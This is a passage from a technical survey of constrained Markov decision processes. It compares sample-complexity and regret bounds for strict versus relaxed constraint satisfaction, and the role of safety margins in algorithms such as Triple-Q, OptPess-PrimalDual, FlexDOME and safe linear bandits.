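The rounding is there for the proof. The algorithm chooses its policies using the same samples that produced the model, so it tends to favour policies that look good because of sampling errors. Standard error bounds for a fixed policy do not cover this. Vaswani and colleagues restrict λ to a finite grid and add a small random amount to each reward, which makes the best action unique at every price on the grid. They can then bound the errors for all these prices at once. The error in the returned policy's reward or cost is of order

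1/√((1 − γ)³N).

Both sample rates follow from this formula. In the relaxed case, if the estimated costs are off by at most 3ε/8, the true optimum satisfies the loosened limit in the estimated model, so the planner can find a policy that looks at least as good in that model. The returned policy's cost can exceed b by up to ε, with 3ε/8 from the looser limit, 3ε/8 from estimation error and ε/4 from inexact planning. Rewards and costs both need an accuracy of order ε, as rewards would without a constraint.

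In the strict case, the margin κ has to cover the errors in cost. By the mixture argument, it can reduce the reward by κ/ζ times the reward range, which is 1/(1 − γ). To keep this loss below ε, κ must be of order ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the learner has to estimate costs to that accuracy. Replacing ε with κ in the relaxed rate gives

1/((1 − γ)³κ²) = 1/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples per state-action pair.

With γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.00025 on a cost that can reach 10. (The proof uses half that margin.)

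A learner with far fewer samples could still respect the limit by using a larger margin. If its cost estimates were accurate only to about 0.1, it could set κ = 0.1, but this might reduce the reward by about 0.1/0.5 of the range, or 2 out of 10. The extra samples let the learner use a smaller margin and keep more of the reward.

A small gap ζ also slows planning, because the number of planning rounds grows like 1/ζ⁴. Halving the gap multiplies the samples by 4 and the planning rounds by 16.

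### Why no algorithm can avoid the factor

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two actions. If γ = 0.9 and the gap is 0.5, the risky action has a total reward of 10 and a cost 0.5 above the limit, and the cautious action has a reward of 0 and a cost 0.5 below it. The best policy takes each action with probability 1/2 and earns a reward of 5.

Now suppose the learner overestimates the cost of the cautious action by 0.1, so it seems only 0.4 below the limit. The planner then takes the cautious action with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, to offset the risky action's excess. The reward drops to 4.44, a loss more than five times the error in the cost. With a gap of 5 and the same error, the loss would be only 0.05. The loss is larger when the gap is small because the error is a much larger share of the slack that the planner uses to offset the excess.

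If the learner instead underestimates the cost by 0.1, its policy exceeds the limit by about 0.05. Relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1 would allow this excess. Under strict feasibility, the learner must guard against it by giving up some reward or collecting more samples.

The proof of the lower bound extends this example to a family of SA + 1 nearly identical problems. The constraint now requires a safety score to reach a threshold. The learner starts at the root of a branching tree and walks to one of S + 1 gates. Each gate has a safe room and a rewarding room behind it. The safe room has no reward and a high safety score, while the rewarding room gives a reward of 1 per step but has a safety score slightly below the threshold. The learner's action in the rewarding room determines its chance of staying there for another step.

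In the baseline problem, the best chance of staying is behind gate 0. In each of the other SA problems, one action behind another gate has a slightly higher chance still. This action raises the room's total reward and total safety score by only about ε′ = ε(1 − γ)ζ. Without the constraint, the learner could ignore such a small difference. With it, the higher score lets the learner choose the rewarding room more often, and that room's total reward is of order 1/(1 − γ). The best achievable reward rises by about

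ε′/((1 − γ)ζ) = ε.

A learner that must come within ε of the optimum in each of these problems therefore has to check all SA actions. Detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε′²) samples per action, and multiplying by SA gives the strict rate in the table.

The lower bound applies when ε is small and γ is close to 1. More states make the tree deeper, so γ has to be high enough that the rewards at the end still count. It is also a worst-case bound. If the best policy's cost is well below the limit, a small error in estimating that cost does not change the plan, and the learner may need far fewer samples.

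### The ratio in numbers

Dividing the strict rate by the relaxed rate gives 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

| Slater gap ζ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible gap is 10, and at that gap strict feasibility has the same rate as relaxed feasibility. For smaller gaps, the ratio of the strict rate to the relaxed rate is 1 divided by the square of the gap's share of its maximum. A gap of 0.5 is 5 per cent of the maximum, so the ratio is 1/0.05² = 400. A longer horizon makes the same absolute gap a smaller share of the maximum, so the figures for γ = 0.99 are 100 times higher.

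These ratios leave out constants and logarithms. The two proofs require different accuracies, which adds a factor of about 39. For ε = 0.1, ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the proofs need 6.4 million samples per state-action pair for the relaxed target and 100 billion for the strict one, and logarithmic factors raise both numbers further. The lower bound confirms how the requirement grows as the gap shrinks, but it does not show that a typical problem needs anywhere near this many samples.

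The same dependence on the gap appears when the goal is the undiscounted long-run average reward per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* replaces the average-reward problem with a discounted one in which 1 − γ is proportional to εζ, so a smaller gap requires a longer effective horizon. Strict feasibility requires on the order of 1/(ε²ζ²) samples per state-action pair, times a factor that depends on the process.

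### Learning without a simulator

Without a simulator, a learner has to reach a state to learn about it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* shows that the rates can still be the same. Its learner acts in K episodes of H steps, and the transition probabilities may differ between steps. The learner plans with a limit of b + ε/2 for the relaxed target and b − ζε/(2H) for the strict one.

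In each episode, the learner plans in its current model with the same kind of primal-dual method, follows the resulting mixture and records the transitions. Two further devices deal with exploration:

- The learner adds a bonus to each estimated reward and subtracts one from each estimated cost. The bonuses are larger for actions it has rarely tried, so these look attractive and it tries them more often.
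- It updates the transition estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled, and it uses only the data since the last update. This keeps the number of different models small enough for the proof to bound their errors together.

Subtracting a bonus makes the learner underestimate costs, so a policy that seems to meet the limit may exceed it. The margin has to offset this. Leaving out logarithms and planning errors, the bounds for the strict target are

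Net violation ≤ √(SAH³K) − κK and

Regret ≤ √(SAH³K) + κHK/ζ.

The cancellation argument for online learning also applies here. A margin of κ = ζε/(2H) adds at most ε/2 per episode to the regret and cancels the overshoot once K is of order SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). For the relaxed target, SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, because the regret is of order √(SAH³K) and the net violation is at most of that order plus εK/2.

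The ratio of the strict formula to the relaxed one is H²/ζ², the same as before with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a gap of 0.5 and ε = 1, the formulas give 40,000 episodes for the relaxed target and 16 million for the strict one, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The relaxed rate matches the known lower bound for episodic problems without constraints. For the strict rate, the paper translates the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. It argues that a simulator can generate whole episodes, so an online learner that beat the bound would also beat it with a simulator. The translation is only a short remark, and it equates samples with episodes. Each episode supplies H samples, but the learner also has H times as much to estimate because each step has its own transition probabilities. The two factors of H plausibly cancel,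 though a full proof would have to construct a hard episodic problem.

The result assumes finitely many states and actions, a single constraint, known reward and cost functions, and a known ζ. Knowing the rewards and costs is a minor assumption because they are easier to learn than the transitions. Zero violation applies only to the mixture of all training policies that the algorithm returns at the end, so individual episodes can exceed the limit in the real environment.

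### When the gap is unknown

The relaxed target does not require ζ. Loosening the limit gives the safest policy some slack even when ζ = 0, and this slack is enough to bound the dual variable, so the relaxed algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues still works.

For the strict target, the learner can estimate the gap in the simulator. It ignores the reward and looks for the policy with the lowest cost, which is an ordinary unconstrained problem. It starts with an error tolerance of 1/(1 − γ) and halves it at each stage, drawing more samples each time. It stops when the estimated gap is at least nine times the current tolerance. With γ = 0.9 and a true gap of 0.5, this happens at the ninth stage, at a tolerance of about 0.04.

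The true gap is then at least 8/9 of the estimate. Using this lower bound in place of the estimate avoids overestimating the gap. The bound is at least 80 per cent of the true gap, so the sample requirement rises by at most about 56 per cent. If the gap is zero, the procedure never stops, so in practice it needs a minimum gap below which it gives up.

The estimate needs far fewer samples than the main task. It takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples per pair, which is ε²(1 − γ)² times the strict rate. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is one ten-thousandth of the strict rate.

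The gap is harder to estimate when there are several constraints, because the learner has to find the policy whose smallest slack is as large as possible. It cannot do this by minimising one cost at a time, since the policy with the lowest fuel use, for example, may have a high risk of collision. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* tightens every limit and also needs a value for this common slack. Without one, the designer cannot tell whether any policy satisfies all the tightened limits.

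An online learner could similarly use its first episodes to run a standard algorithm that only minimises cost. At the rate for unconstrained problems, this would take on the order of SAH³/ζ² episodes, a fraction ε²/H² of the strict total. But the learner does not yet know which actions have low cost, so these episodes can also exceed the limit.

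## Margins during online exploration: fixed and shrinking

During online exploration, a learner collects data with the policies it is still improving, and the reward and cost of every episode count. Its errors are largest at the start and shrink as it collects more data. A designer can fix one margin for the whole run or let the margin shrink as the errors do.

### Triple-Q: one margin for the whole run

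*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) presents Triple-Q as the first algorithm to combine zero net violation with slowly growing regret without a simulator or an estimate of the transition probabilities. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, Triple-Q's two main tables have 200,000 entries in total, while an estimate of the transition probabilities would have 100 million.

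One table, Q(s, a), holds the estimated future reward of each action and the other, D(s, a), its estimated future cost, with separate entries for every step of the episode. The third component is a single number, the virtual queue Z, which keeps a running record of past excess as in Yu and Neely's algorithm. (Wei and colleagues keep a safety score above a threshold, so the signs here are reversed.) In each state the learner takes the action that maximises

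Q(s, a) − (Z / K^(1/5)) · D(s, a),

where K is the number of episodes. The factor in front of D is the price of cost.

After each step, the learner moves both entries for the previous state and action towards what it has just observed plus the estimate for the next action. Triple-Q uses the estimate for the action it takes next, not the highest reward estimate in the next state as standard Q-learning does, because the weight on the constraint may rule out the action with the highest reward. It also applies exploration bonuses to both tables, as the online learner in the previous section did.

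The queue changes only once per frame, a block of K^(3/5) episodes:

Z ← max(0, Z + average estimated cost in the frame − b + κ).

A run of 100,000 episodes is divided into 100 frames of 1,000 episodes. The constraint multiplier stays constant within each frame so that the tables have time to adapt to it. Visit counts restart with every frame, and new observations keep a high weight. On the hundredth visit in a frame, the new observation has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average.

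The margin is

κ = 8H³ √(SAι³) / K^(1/5), with ι = 128 log(K√(2SAH)).

Regret of order K^(4/5) follows from three contributions that all grow at this rate:

- The margin costs at most κH/ζ per episode, which adds up to order K · K^(−1/5) = K^(4/5).
- The tables' total error within a frame is of order √(K^(3/5) · K^(1/5)) = K^(2/5), and there are K^(2/5) frames.
- The delayed reaction of the queue adds an error of order K / K^(1/5).

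Longer frames would make the tables more accurate, but the Lagrange multiplier would react more slowly. For the multiplier to reach order 1/ζ, the queue must grow to order K^(1/5)/ζ. Each unit in the queue represents an average excess of 1 over a frame of K^(3/5) episodes, so the total excess can reach order K^(4/5)/ζ before the multiplier is large enough. This is why Wei and colleagues need a margin as large as K^(−1/5). When they wrote, it was an open question whether any model-free method could do better than K^(4/5).

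Their bound on the expected net violation is

(54H⁴ι/ζ) log(16H²√ι/ζ) K^(3/5) + (4H√ι/ζ) K^(4/5) − 5H³√(SAι³) K^(4/5).

The margin supplies the negative term. The bound requires

K ≥ (16H³√(SAι³) / ζ)⁵,

which is the familiar condition κ ≤ ζ/2 in another form. To get zero violation, the theorem also requires K ≥ e^(1/ζ). The second and third terms grow at the same rate in K, but the third contains an extra factor of ι, which is at least 128 log K. Once log K is at least 1/ζ, the third term is the larger one. Net violation is then at most zero, both in expectation and with high probability.

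"Sufficiently large K" is a very strong condition here. In the problem with one state, one step, two actions and a gap of 0.3, the first requirement is about 10^40 episodes. The second is only 28 episodes, and it matters only for gaps below about 0.01.

Triple-Q does not need ζ as an input, unlike most of the algorithms discussed so far. But a designer who does not know ζ cannot check whether K is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

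### OptPess-PrimalDual: a margin that shrinks

Liu and colleagues get regret of order √K by estimating the transition probabilities. Their algorithm OptPess-PrimalDual plans a new policy for every episode in the estimated model, using a price of λ/η. It then updates the queue λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + estimated cost − b + κₖ), with η = (b − c⁰) H√k in episode k,

where c⁰ is again the known cost of an unknown safe policy. The margin in episode k is

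κₖ = 5H² √(S³A) · (Lₖ + 1) / √(k Lₖ), with Lₖ = log(16S²AHk/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

The formula is a constant times the derivative of √(k Lₖ), so the margins of the first K episodes add up to about 10H²√(S³A K L_K). The cost estimates fall below the true costs by at most about 8H²√(S³A K L_K) in total, and the queue grows to at most about 4H²√K plus a constant. The margins cover both, so the net violation stays below a constant for every K.

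Over a run of K episodes, a fixed margin of c/√K adds up to c√K, the same order as a shrinking margin of c/√k, but it gives less protection along the way. Suppose the overshoot after k episodes is c√k and the run has 10,000 episodes. After 100 episodes, the overshoot is 10c. By then the fixed margin has added up to only c, and the shrinking margin to more than 18c. With the shrinking margin, the guarantee holds whenever the run stops, and the margin does not depend on K.

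The shrinking margin also accounts for the largest part of the regret. It adds at most κₖH/(b − c⁰) in episode k, which sums to order H³√(S³AK)/(b − c⁰) over K episodes.

The constant in the violation bound comes from the early episodes, before κₖ falls to half of the known slack. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a slack of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, κₖ takes about 700 billion episodes to fall that far. The bound allows an excess of up to H − b in each of these episodes.

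Such a large margin quickly produces a very large penalty on estimated cost. This penalty pushes the learner towards untested actions, some of which may have high true costs, because the algorithm subtracts its exploration bonus from the estimated costs. In this example, an action the learner has never tried has an estimated cost hundreds of units below zero, although its true cost is between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes.

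#### The queue as part of the state

A changing price also changes the reward the learner plans for, which makes good bounds harder to prove when a task has no episodes and simply continues. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid this by making the running total of excess, z, part of the state. The reward for a step that moves the total from z to z′ is

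r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′).

The penalty function Φ is zero when z is negative, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. Its slope is the rate at which violations are penalized, and the straight part keeps that rate bounded. The differences cancel when summed, so the total is the ordinary reward minus the penalty on the final value of z. Because the rule for updating z is known, the learner still has to estimate only the original transition probabilities.

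Without a margin, this gives regret and net violation of order √T over T steps. By the general cancellation argument, a margin of order 1/√T should remove the net violation and keep regret at order √T, provided the tightened problem still satisfies the paper's assumptions. However, the learner can exceed the limit without a penalty while z is well below zero.

### How often a learner with zero net violation breaks the limit

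Triple-Q and OptPess-PrimalDual choose the single best action in each state given the current Lagrange multiplier. In the problem with the cautious and the risky action, such a policy has a cost of either 0 or 1, so it cannot have a cost of 0.3.

Suppose the learner knows the rewards and costs exactly. It takes the risky action when the price is below 1 and the cautious one when the price is above 1. A risky episode raises the queue by 0.7 and a cautious one lowers it by 0.3, so the learner takes the risky action in three episodes out of ten. The net violation stays close to zero, but each risky episode exceeds the limit by 0.7, so the strong violation over 10,000 episodes is about 2,100.

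A margin of 0.02 reduces the number of risky episodes from 3,000 to 2,800. The net violation drops to −200, but the strong violation is still 1,960. Only a margin equal to the Slater gap of 0.3 would prevent these violations, and then the learner would never take the risky action.

Triple-Q's violations would also come in long runs, because the algorithm keeps the weight on the constraint constant for a whole frame. With 100,000 episodes, the learner could exceed the limit for about 1,000 episodes in a row.

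The best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.3 in every episode, so to find it a learner has to use randomised policies and settle on that probability. Adjusting the probabilities gradually does not by itself damp the swings. The damping that Stooke and colleagues describe needs curvature, but the Lagrangian of a CMDP is linear in both the occupancy measure and the dual variable.

### FlexDOME: a margin for each episode's error

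Zuo and colleagues add the missing curvature. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, works with

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b + κₜ) + τₜ(Ent(π) + λ²/2),

where the policy maximises L and the dual variable minimises it. Ent(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and τₜ sets the strength of both added terms. The entropy term discourages the policy from jumping to a single action. The quadratic term works as in the method of Mahdavi and colleagues. The updates are

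πₜ₊₁(a | s) is proportional to πₜ(a | s) · exp(ηₜ Q(s, a)), and

λₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜτₜ) λₜ + ηₜ (estimated C(πₜ) − b + κₜ), kept between 0 and 4H/ζ.

Here Q(s, a) combines the estimated reward, the cost weighted by the Lagrange multiplier, and the entropy bonus. The regularised problem has a single saddle point, and the updates move towards it instead of oscillating around it.

Regularisation makes the margin necessary because it leaves the cost above the tightened limit. At the saddle point, the quadratic term balances this excess, so C(π) − (b − κ) = τλ. In the two-action problem with τ = 0.1 and no margin, the learner's probability of taking the risky action settles at 0.404. Regularisation removes the swings, but every episode exceeds the limit by 0.104. A margin of 0.108 brings the probability back to 0.3.

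#### The trade-off in a single episode

Let dₜ = H^(3/2)√(2Φₜ), where Φₜ measures how far the current policy and dual variable are from the saddle point. Once κₜ is at most ζ/2, Zuo and colleagues show that in every episode

Reward shortfall ≤ dₜ + H log(A) τₜ + (H/ζ) κₜ and

Excess cost ≤ max(0, dₜ + (4H/ζ) τₜ − κₜ).

A larger margin reduces both reward and constraint violation in the same episode. To prevent violations, the margin in each episode must be at least as large as the error in that episode.

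The margin must therefore shrink no faster than the error. If the ratio of error to margin converges to a value below 1, only finitely many episodes exceed the limit. For example, if the error is 0.8t^(−1/6) + t^(−1/3) and the margin is t^(−1/6), the margin covers the error from episode 15,625 onwards, and the strong violation before that is at most about 190. With a margin of t^(−1/4), the early episodes may look similar, but the error always exceeds the margin. By episode 1,000,000, the bound on strong violation is about 69,000 and still growing.

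#### Choosing the schedules

FlexDOME uses a step size of ηₜ = t^(−5/6) and regularisation of τₜ = t^(−1/6). Their product is 1/t, so each update removes a fraction 1/t of the remaining squared distance. The error in an episode then has four parts:

| Source of error | Rate, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| Distance at the start | t^(−1/2) |
| Finite step size | t^(−1/3) |
| Estimating the environment | t^(−1/6) |
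| Regularisation | t^(−1/6) |

The estimation errors over t episodes add up to order √t. Multiplying this sum by the step size gives a squared distance of order t^(−1/3), so the distance is of order t^(−1/6).

Weaker regularisation would not help. If τₜ were t^(−x) and the step size t^(−(1−x)), the regularisation error would shrink like t^(−x) and the estimation error like t^(−(1/4−x/2)). Increasing x makes the regularisation error shrink faster but the estimation error shrink more slowly, so the best choice is x = 1/6, where the two rates are equal. The margin must match the slowest rate, so it is of order t^(−1/6), with a logarithmic factor.

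Summing the margin t^(−1/6) over T episodes gives order T^(5/6), which is the bound on strong regret. Strong regret counts only the episodes where the reward falls short. The strong violation is constant up to logarithmic factors. The tradeoff is that the margin shrinks very slowly, since halving it takes about 64 times as many episodes.

Zuo and colleagues also prove that the latest policy satisfies the constraint exactly and loses at most order ε of reward after about ε^(−4) log(1/ε) updates, given a fixed step size of order ε³ and regularisation and margin of order ε. The proof assumes that the learner knows the environment, so it covers the optimisation but not the errors from exploring. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also studies whether the latest policy converges.

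### What the experiments say about the constants

The experiments use random CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and one constraint. Zuo and colleagues compared FlexDOME with an ordinary primal-dual method and with UOpt-RPGPD, a regularised method by Kitamura and co-authors (2024). They ran each method for 80,000 episodes and averaged the results over 5 random seeds. The learner is given the constraint's limit in one version of the experiments and has to estimate it from noisy samples in the other.

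With the noisy limit, only FlexDOME kept the violation in each episode close to zero. The other two methods oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. With the known limit, FlexDOME was again the safest, but it lost slightly more reward than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the regularisation brought back severe oscillations, which supports the claim that a margin alone is not enough.

These runs used the theoretical margin multiplied by 10^(−5). The Slater gap here is at most 2.5. Even at that value, the formula gives a margin of about 26,000 in the first episode and 4,900 in the last, although the total cost of an episode cannot exceed 5. The scaled margin falls from about 0.26 to 0.05 over the run. The experimenters also multiplied the exploration bonus by 10^(−3).

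With the unscaled formula, the margin would first fit within half of the gap after about 10^27 episodes. The proof uses the worst-case violation for every earlier episode, so the "near-constant" bound on strong violation can be as large as about 10^28 in this problem, which gives no useful guarantee for a run of 80,000 episodes. Halving a small gap ζ makes this unprotected stage roughly 500 times as long.

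The same calculation for the three algorithms, with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.01 where it applies, gives these figures:

| Algorithm | Margin | Episodes until the margin is half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Triple-Q | Fixed, of order K^(−1/5) | 10^58 |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Of order k^(−1/2) | 7 × 10^11 |
| FlexDOME | Of order t^(−1/6) | 10^38 |

For Triple-Q, this is the minimum length of the whole run. The exponents explain most of the differences. If a constant in the formula is 10 times too large, a margin of order k^(−1/2) takes 100 times as many episodes to shrink to a given size, and a margin of order t^(−1/6) takes a million times as many.

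The scaled margin worked well, so the true errors must be far smaller than the bounds. But Zuo and colleagues chose the scale through trial runs, testing a range of values and picking one that kept violations near zero without losing much reward. Without a simulator, trial runs with too small a margin would break the limit in the real environment.

The test problem is also unusually simple because the safety score of every action is 1 minus its reward, so the constraint is a cap on total reward. Any policy that earns exactly the permitted total is optimal, and each unit of margin lowers the reward by one unit. The problem therefore tests whether a learner can settle at a level without oscillating, but not whether it can find the few policies that combine high reward with low cost, which is the harder part of many constrained problems.

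### Is a constant violation worth the extra regret?

Several primal-dual methods without a decaying margin have better regret than FlexDOME but let strong violation grow. In a comparison table by Zuo and colleagues, Müller and co-authors (2023) achieve regret and strong violation of order √T using a policy already known to be safe. Stradi and co-authors (2025) and Zhu and co-authors (2025) reach the same rates without one. Those guarantees apply to averaged policies, while methods with a guarantee for the latest policy had much weaker bounds, T^0.93 for Müller and co-authors (2024) and T^(6/7) for Kitamura and co-authors. The table sets all constants to 1 and ignores logarithms.

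| Method | Strong regret at T = 1,000,000 | Strong violation at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √T methods | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FlexDOME | 100,000 | 1 |
| Kitamura and co-authors | 139,000 | 139,000 |
| Müller and co-authors (2024) | 380,000 | 380,000 |

On these figures, FlexDOME does better in both columns than the other two methods for the latest policy. Compared with the √T methods, it loses about 99,000 more units of reward and avoids about 1,000 units of violation. This is worthwhile only if a unit of violation does at least as much harm as losing about 100 units of reward. This threshold grows like T^(1/3), so it is 10 times as high for a run 1,000 times as long.

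A √T bound on strong violation is fairly informative because episodes below the limit do not offset those above it. If the total violation is 1,000 over a million episodes, at most 10,000 episodes can exceed the limit by more than 0.1. A policy drawn at random from the run therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it by that much. The bad episodes could still come at the end, which is the risk that Zuo and colleagues see in guarantees for averaged policies.

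A fixed margin can make violations rarer in such a method too. By the counting argument for online learning, a margin of T^(−1/4) limits the number of violating episodes to order T^(3/4) and raises the regret to order T^(3/4), which is still below T^(5/6). The margin does not reduce the strong violation to a constant.

Stradi and co-authors also offer another option, a 2025 method for adversarial losses that combines near-constant strong violation with regret of order √T. This is ordinary regret, in which good and bad episodes cancel, and the convergence guarantee again concerns averaged policies. None of the near-constant bounds rules out violations in the first episodes. OptPess-LP, the other algorithm of Liu and colleagues, avoids them by starting with a policy already known to be safe.

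## Feasible in every episode: margins computed from uncertainty

A margin that depends only on the episode number is the same for every policy. After 1,000 episodes, a learner may have estimated the cost of its usual policy to within 0.01 and have almost no data about a policy it has never tried. A margin large enough for the untried policy would be much too large for the usual one.

Algorithms that keep every episode within the limit therefore calculate a separate margin for each policy. Let Ĉₖ(π) be the estimated cost of policy π at the start of episode k, and let κₖ(π) be the half-width of a confidence interval around it. The learner may use only policies with

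Ĉₖ(π) ≤ b − κₖ(π).

In other words, the upper end of the interval must be at most b. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true costs throughout the run. Every policy the learner uses then stays within the true limit, which is the definition of per-episode feasibility.

Researchers call this rule pessimism about cost, and they usually combine it with optimism about reward, so the learner picks the permitted policy with the highest upper estimate of reward. Optimism favours policies the learner has little data on, but the cost rule excludes them until the learner has enough data on their costs.

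### A safe set that grows with the data

The idea is easiest to follow in a linear bandit problem, which has no states. In each round the learner picks an action x and sees a noisy outcome whose expected value is linear in x.

Suppose the action is a dose x between 0 and 1. A higher dose is always better, but the cost, a·x, must not exceed 1. The true value of a is 1.25, so doses up to 0.8 are safe, but the learner knows only that a is between 0 and 2. After each dose, it observes the cost with a random error. The half-width of its interval for a is 0.5 divided by the square root of the sum of all squared doses so far. (In the exact formula, the numerator grows slowly with the number of rounds.) The table assumes that the estimate of a equals the true value once there are data, and that the learner raises the dose only at the times listed.

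| Doses so far | Interval for a | Largest permitted dose | Margin at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 1.172 to 1.328 | 0.753 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 1.229 to 1.271 | 0.787 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 1.244 to 1.256 | 0.796 | 0.005 |

The learner starts at 0.5 because that dose is safe for every value of a in its initial uncertainty set, and it approaches 0.8 from below. If it adjusted the dose after every round, the margin and the reward lost per round would both shrink roughly like 1/√t, so the total reward lost over T rounds would be of order √T.

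With several dimensions, the margin also depends on the direction of the action:

κₜ(x) = βₜ √(xᵀ Aₜ⁻¹ x),

where Aₜ is the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over past actions plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and βₜ sets the confidence level. Suppose the learner has given one drug 100 times and another 4 times, always separately and at a dose of 0.5. With βₜ = 0.5, the margin for another such dose is about 0.05 for the first drug and 0.25 for the other.

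*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) uses a margin of this kind in its algorithm, Safe-LUCB. The learner sees only its losses, but it can learn about the constraint from them because both depend on the same unknown vector. It starts with random actions from a small set that is safe for every possible value of this vector. Later it picks the action in the current safe set with the lowest optimistic loss.

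The regret depends on how far the best safe action is below the limit. If the learner knows this distance and it is positive, a random phase of order log T rounds is enough, and the regret is of order √T. But because the set of actions is convex and the loss is linear, a positive distance means that the limit restricts only what the learner can try, without affecting which action is best.

If the best action is exactly at the limit, the regret bound rises to order T^(2/3). After T′ random rounds, the safe set is smaller than the true one by a margin of order 1/√T′, which adds a loss of order T/√T′ over the run. The sum T′ + T/√T′ is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3).

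Amani and colleagues left open whether a better rate was possible in this case. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) drops the separate random phase in a related problem. There, the learner observes rewards and costs, and the limit applies to the expected cost of a randomised policy. The paper's algorithm, OPLB, picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. For finitely many actions, Zuo and Stradi list the regret of this approach as √T divided by the slack of a known safe action. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) presents OPLB alongside a stricter version in which the chosen action itself must be safe with high probability. If the learner doesn't know the safe action's reward and cost, it can estimate them in a warm-up phase.

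### Costs that are not linear

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) extends the idea to general classes of constraint functions. The learner keeps every function that fits the observed constraint values well enough. An action is in the optimistic set if it satisfies the constraint under at least one of these functions, and in the pessimistic set if it does so under all of them. After 16 doses in the example, the optimistic set goes up to 1 and the pessimistic set to 0.667.

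An ordinary online learning algorithm that ignores safety then recommends an action from the optimistic set, and a conversion rule moves it into the pessimistic set. For a linear constraint, the rule scales the action towards zero until it is safe under every remaining function, so a recommended dose of 1 becomes 0.667.

The conversion adds to the loss, but the converted action may be informative if the remaining functions disagree about it. The regret bound is the regret of the ordinary algorithm plus the product of two factors. The first is the largest loss that the conversion adds per unit of disagreement, and the second is the total disagreement over the run. The total disagreement depends on the eluder dimension of the function class, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which two functions can still differ noticeably on each new action although they nearly agree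 on all earlier ones. For linear functions of d variables, this dimension is roughly proportional to d.

With linear losses and a linear constraint, the regret is of order (d/r)√T up to logarithmic factors, where r is the radius of the region the learner knows to be safe. Sridharan and Yoo compare this with the T^(2/3) regret of an earlier method that explored first and optimised later. Their learner sees the whole loss function after each round, unlike a bandit learner.

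They also show that the problem is much simpler when only the sum of the constraint values matters. The learner can then play the recommended actions directly, and the total disagreement bounds the net violation.

### What the learner must know at the start

In a CMDP with H steps per episode and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the only known bounds on a policy's total cost before the learner has data are 0 and H. Any limit that matters is below H, so the pessimistic rule permits no policy. Someone therefore has to supply a policy already known to be safe.

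Some safe starting points don't let the learner find other safe actions. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the constraint is f·x ≤ 0, f can be any vector of length at most 1, and the only action known to be safe is x = 0. Playing 0 reveals nothing about f because f·0 is always zero, so the learner can never rule out any f and has to play 0 forever.

They prove a more general version of this result. Suppose the learner knows the constraint exactly on some set of safe actions but can't be sure that any action outside the set is safe. If the best action in the set has loss c higher than that of the best safe action overall, any learner that must stay safe has regret at least cT.

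A limit on expected cost is easier to work with, because the learner can randomise. Suppose a known action costs 0.2, an unrelated new action costs anything from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.5. The learner could never try the new action if every action had to be safe, but when only the expected cost counts, it can take the new action with probability 0.375 straight away, because even in the worst case the expected cost is 0.625 · 0.2 + 0.375 · 1 = 0.5. The more slack the known action has, the more the learner can explore, which is why the safe policy's slack appears in the regret bounds of algorithms that rely on one.

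### OptPess-LP

Liu and colleagues assume that the learner knows a safe policy π⁰ and its cost c⁰. (They also show how to relax the assumption about c⁰.) Let ζ⁰ = b − c⁰ be the slack of this policy, which is at most the Slater gap ζ. At the start of each episode, OptPess-LP goes through these steps:

1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier visits to each state and action at each step of the episode. After N visits, its confidence radius is β = √(Z/N), with Z = log(16S²AHK/δ).
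2. It adds a penalty of (1 + HS)β to the estimated cost of that state and action. One β covers the error in the cost itself. The rest covers the transitions, since the probability of each of the S next states can be off by β and a wrong next state can change the later cost by at most H.
3. It calculates the penalised cost of π⁰ in the estimated model. If this is at least b − ζ⁰/2, the learner runs π⁰ for another episode.
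4. Otherwise it solves a linear programme for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a penalised cost of at most b.

The margin κₖ(π) is therefore (1 + HS) times the expected sum of β over an episode under π. It is large for policies that often visit states and actions the learner has rarely tried.

The threshold in step 3 ensures that when the algorithm switches to the linear programme, π⁰ has a slack of more than ζ⁰/2 even in the pessimistic problem. Many policies close to π⁰ are then permitted too, including some that occasionally explore.

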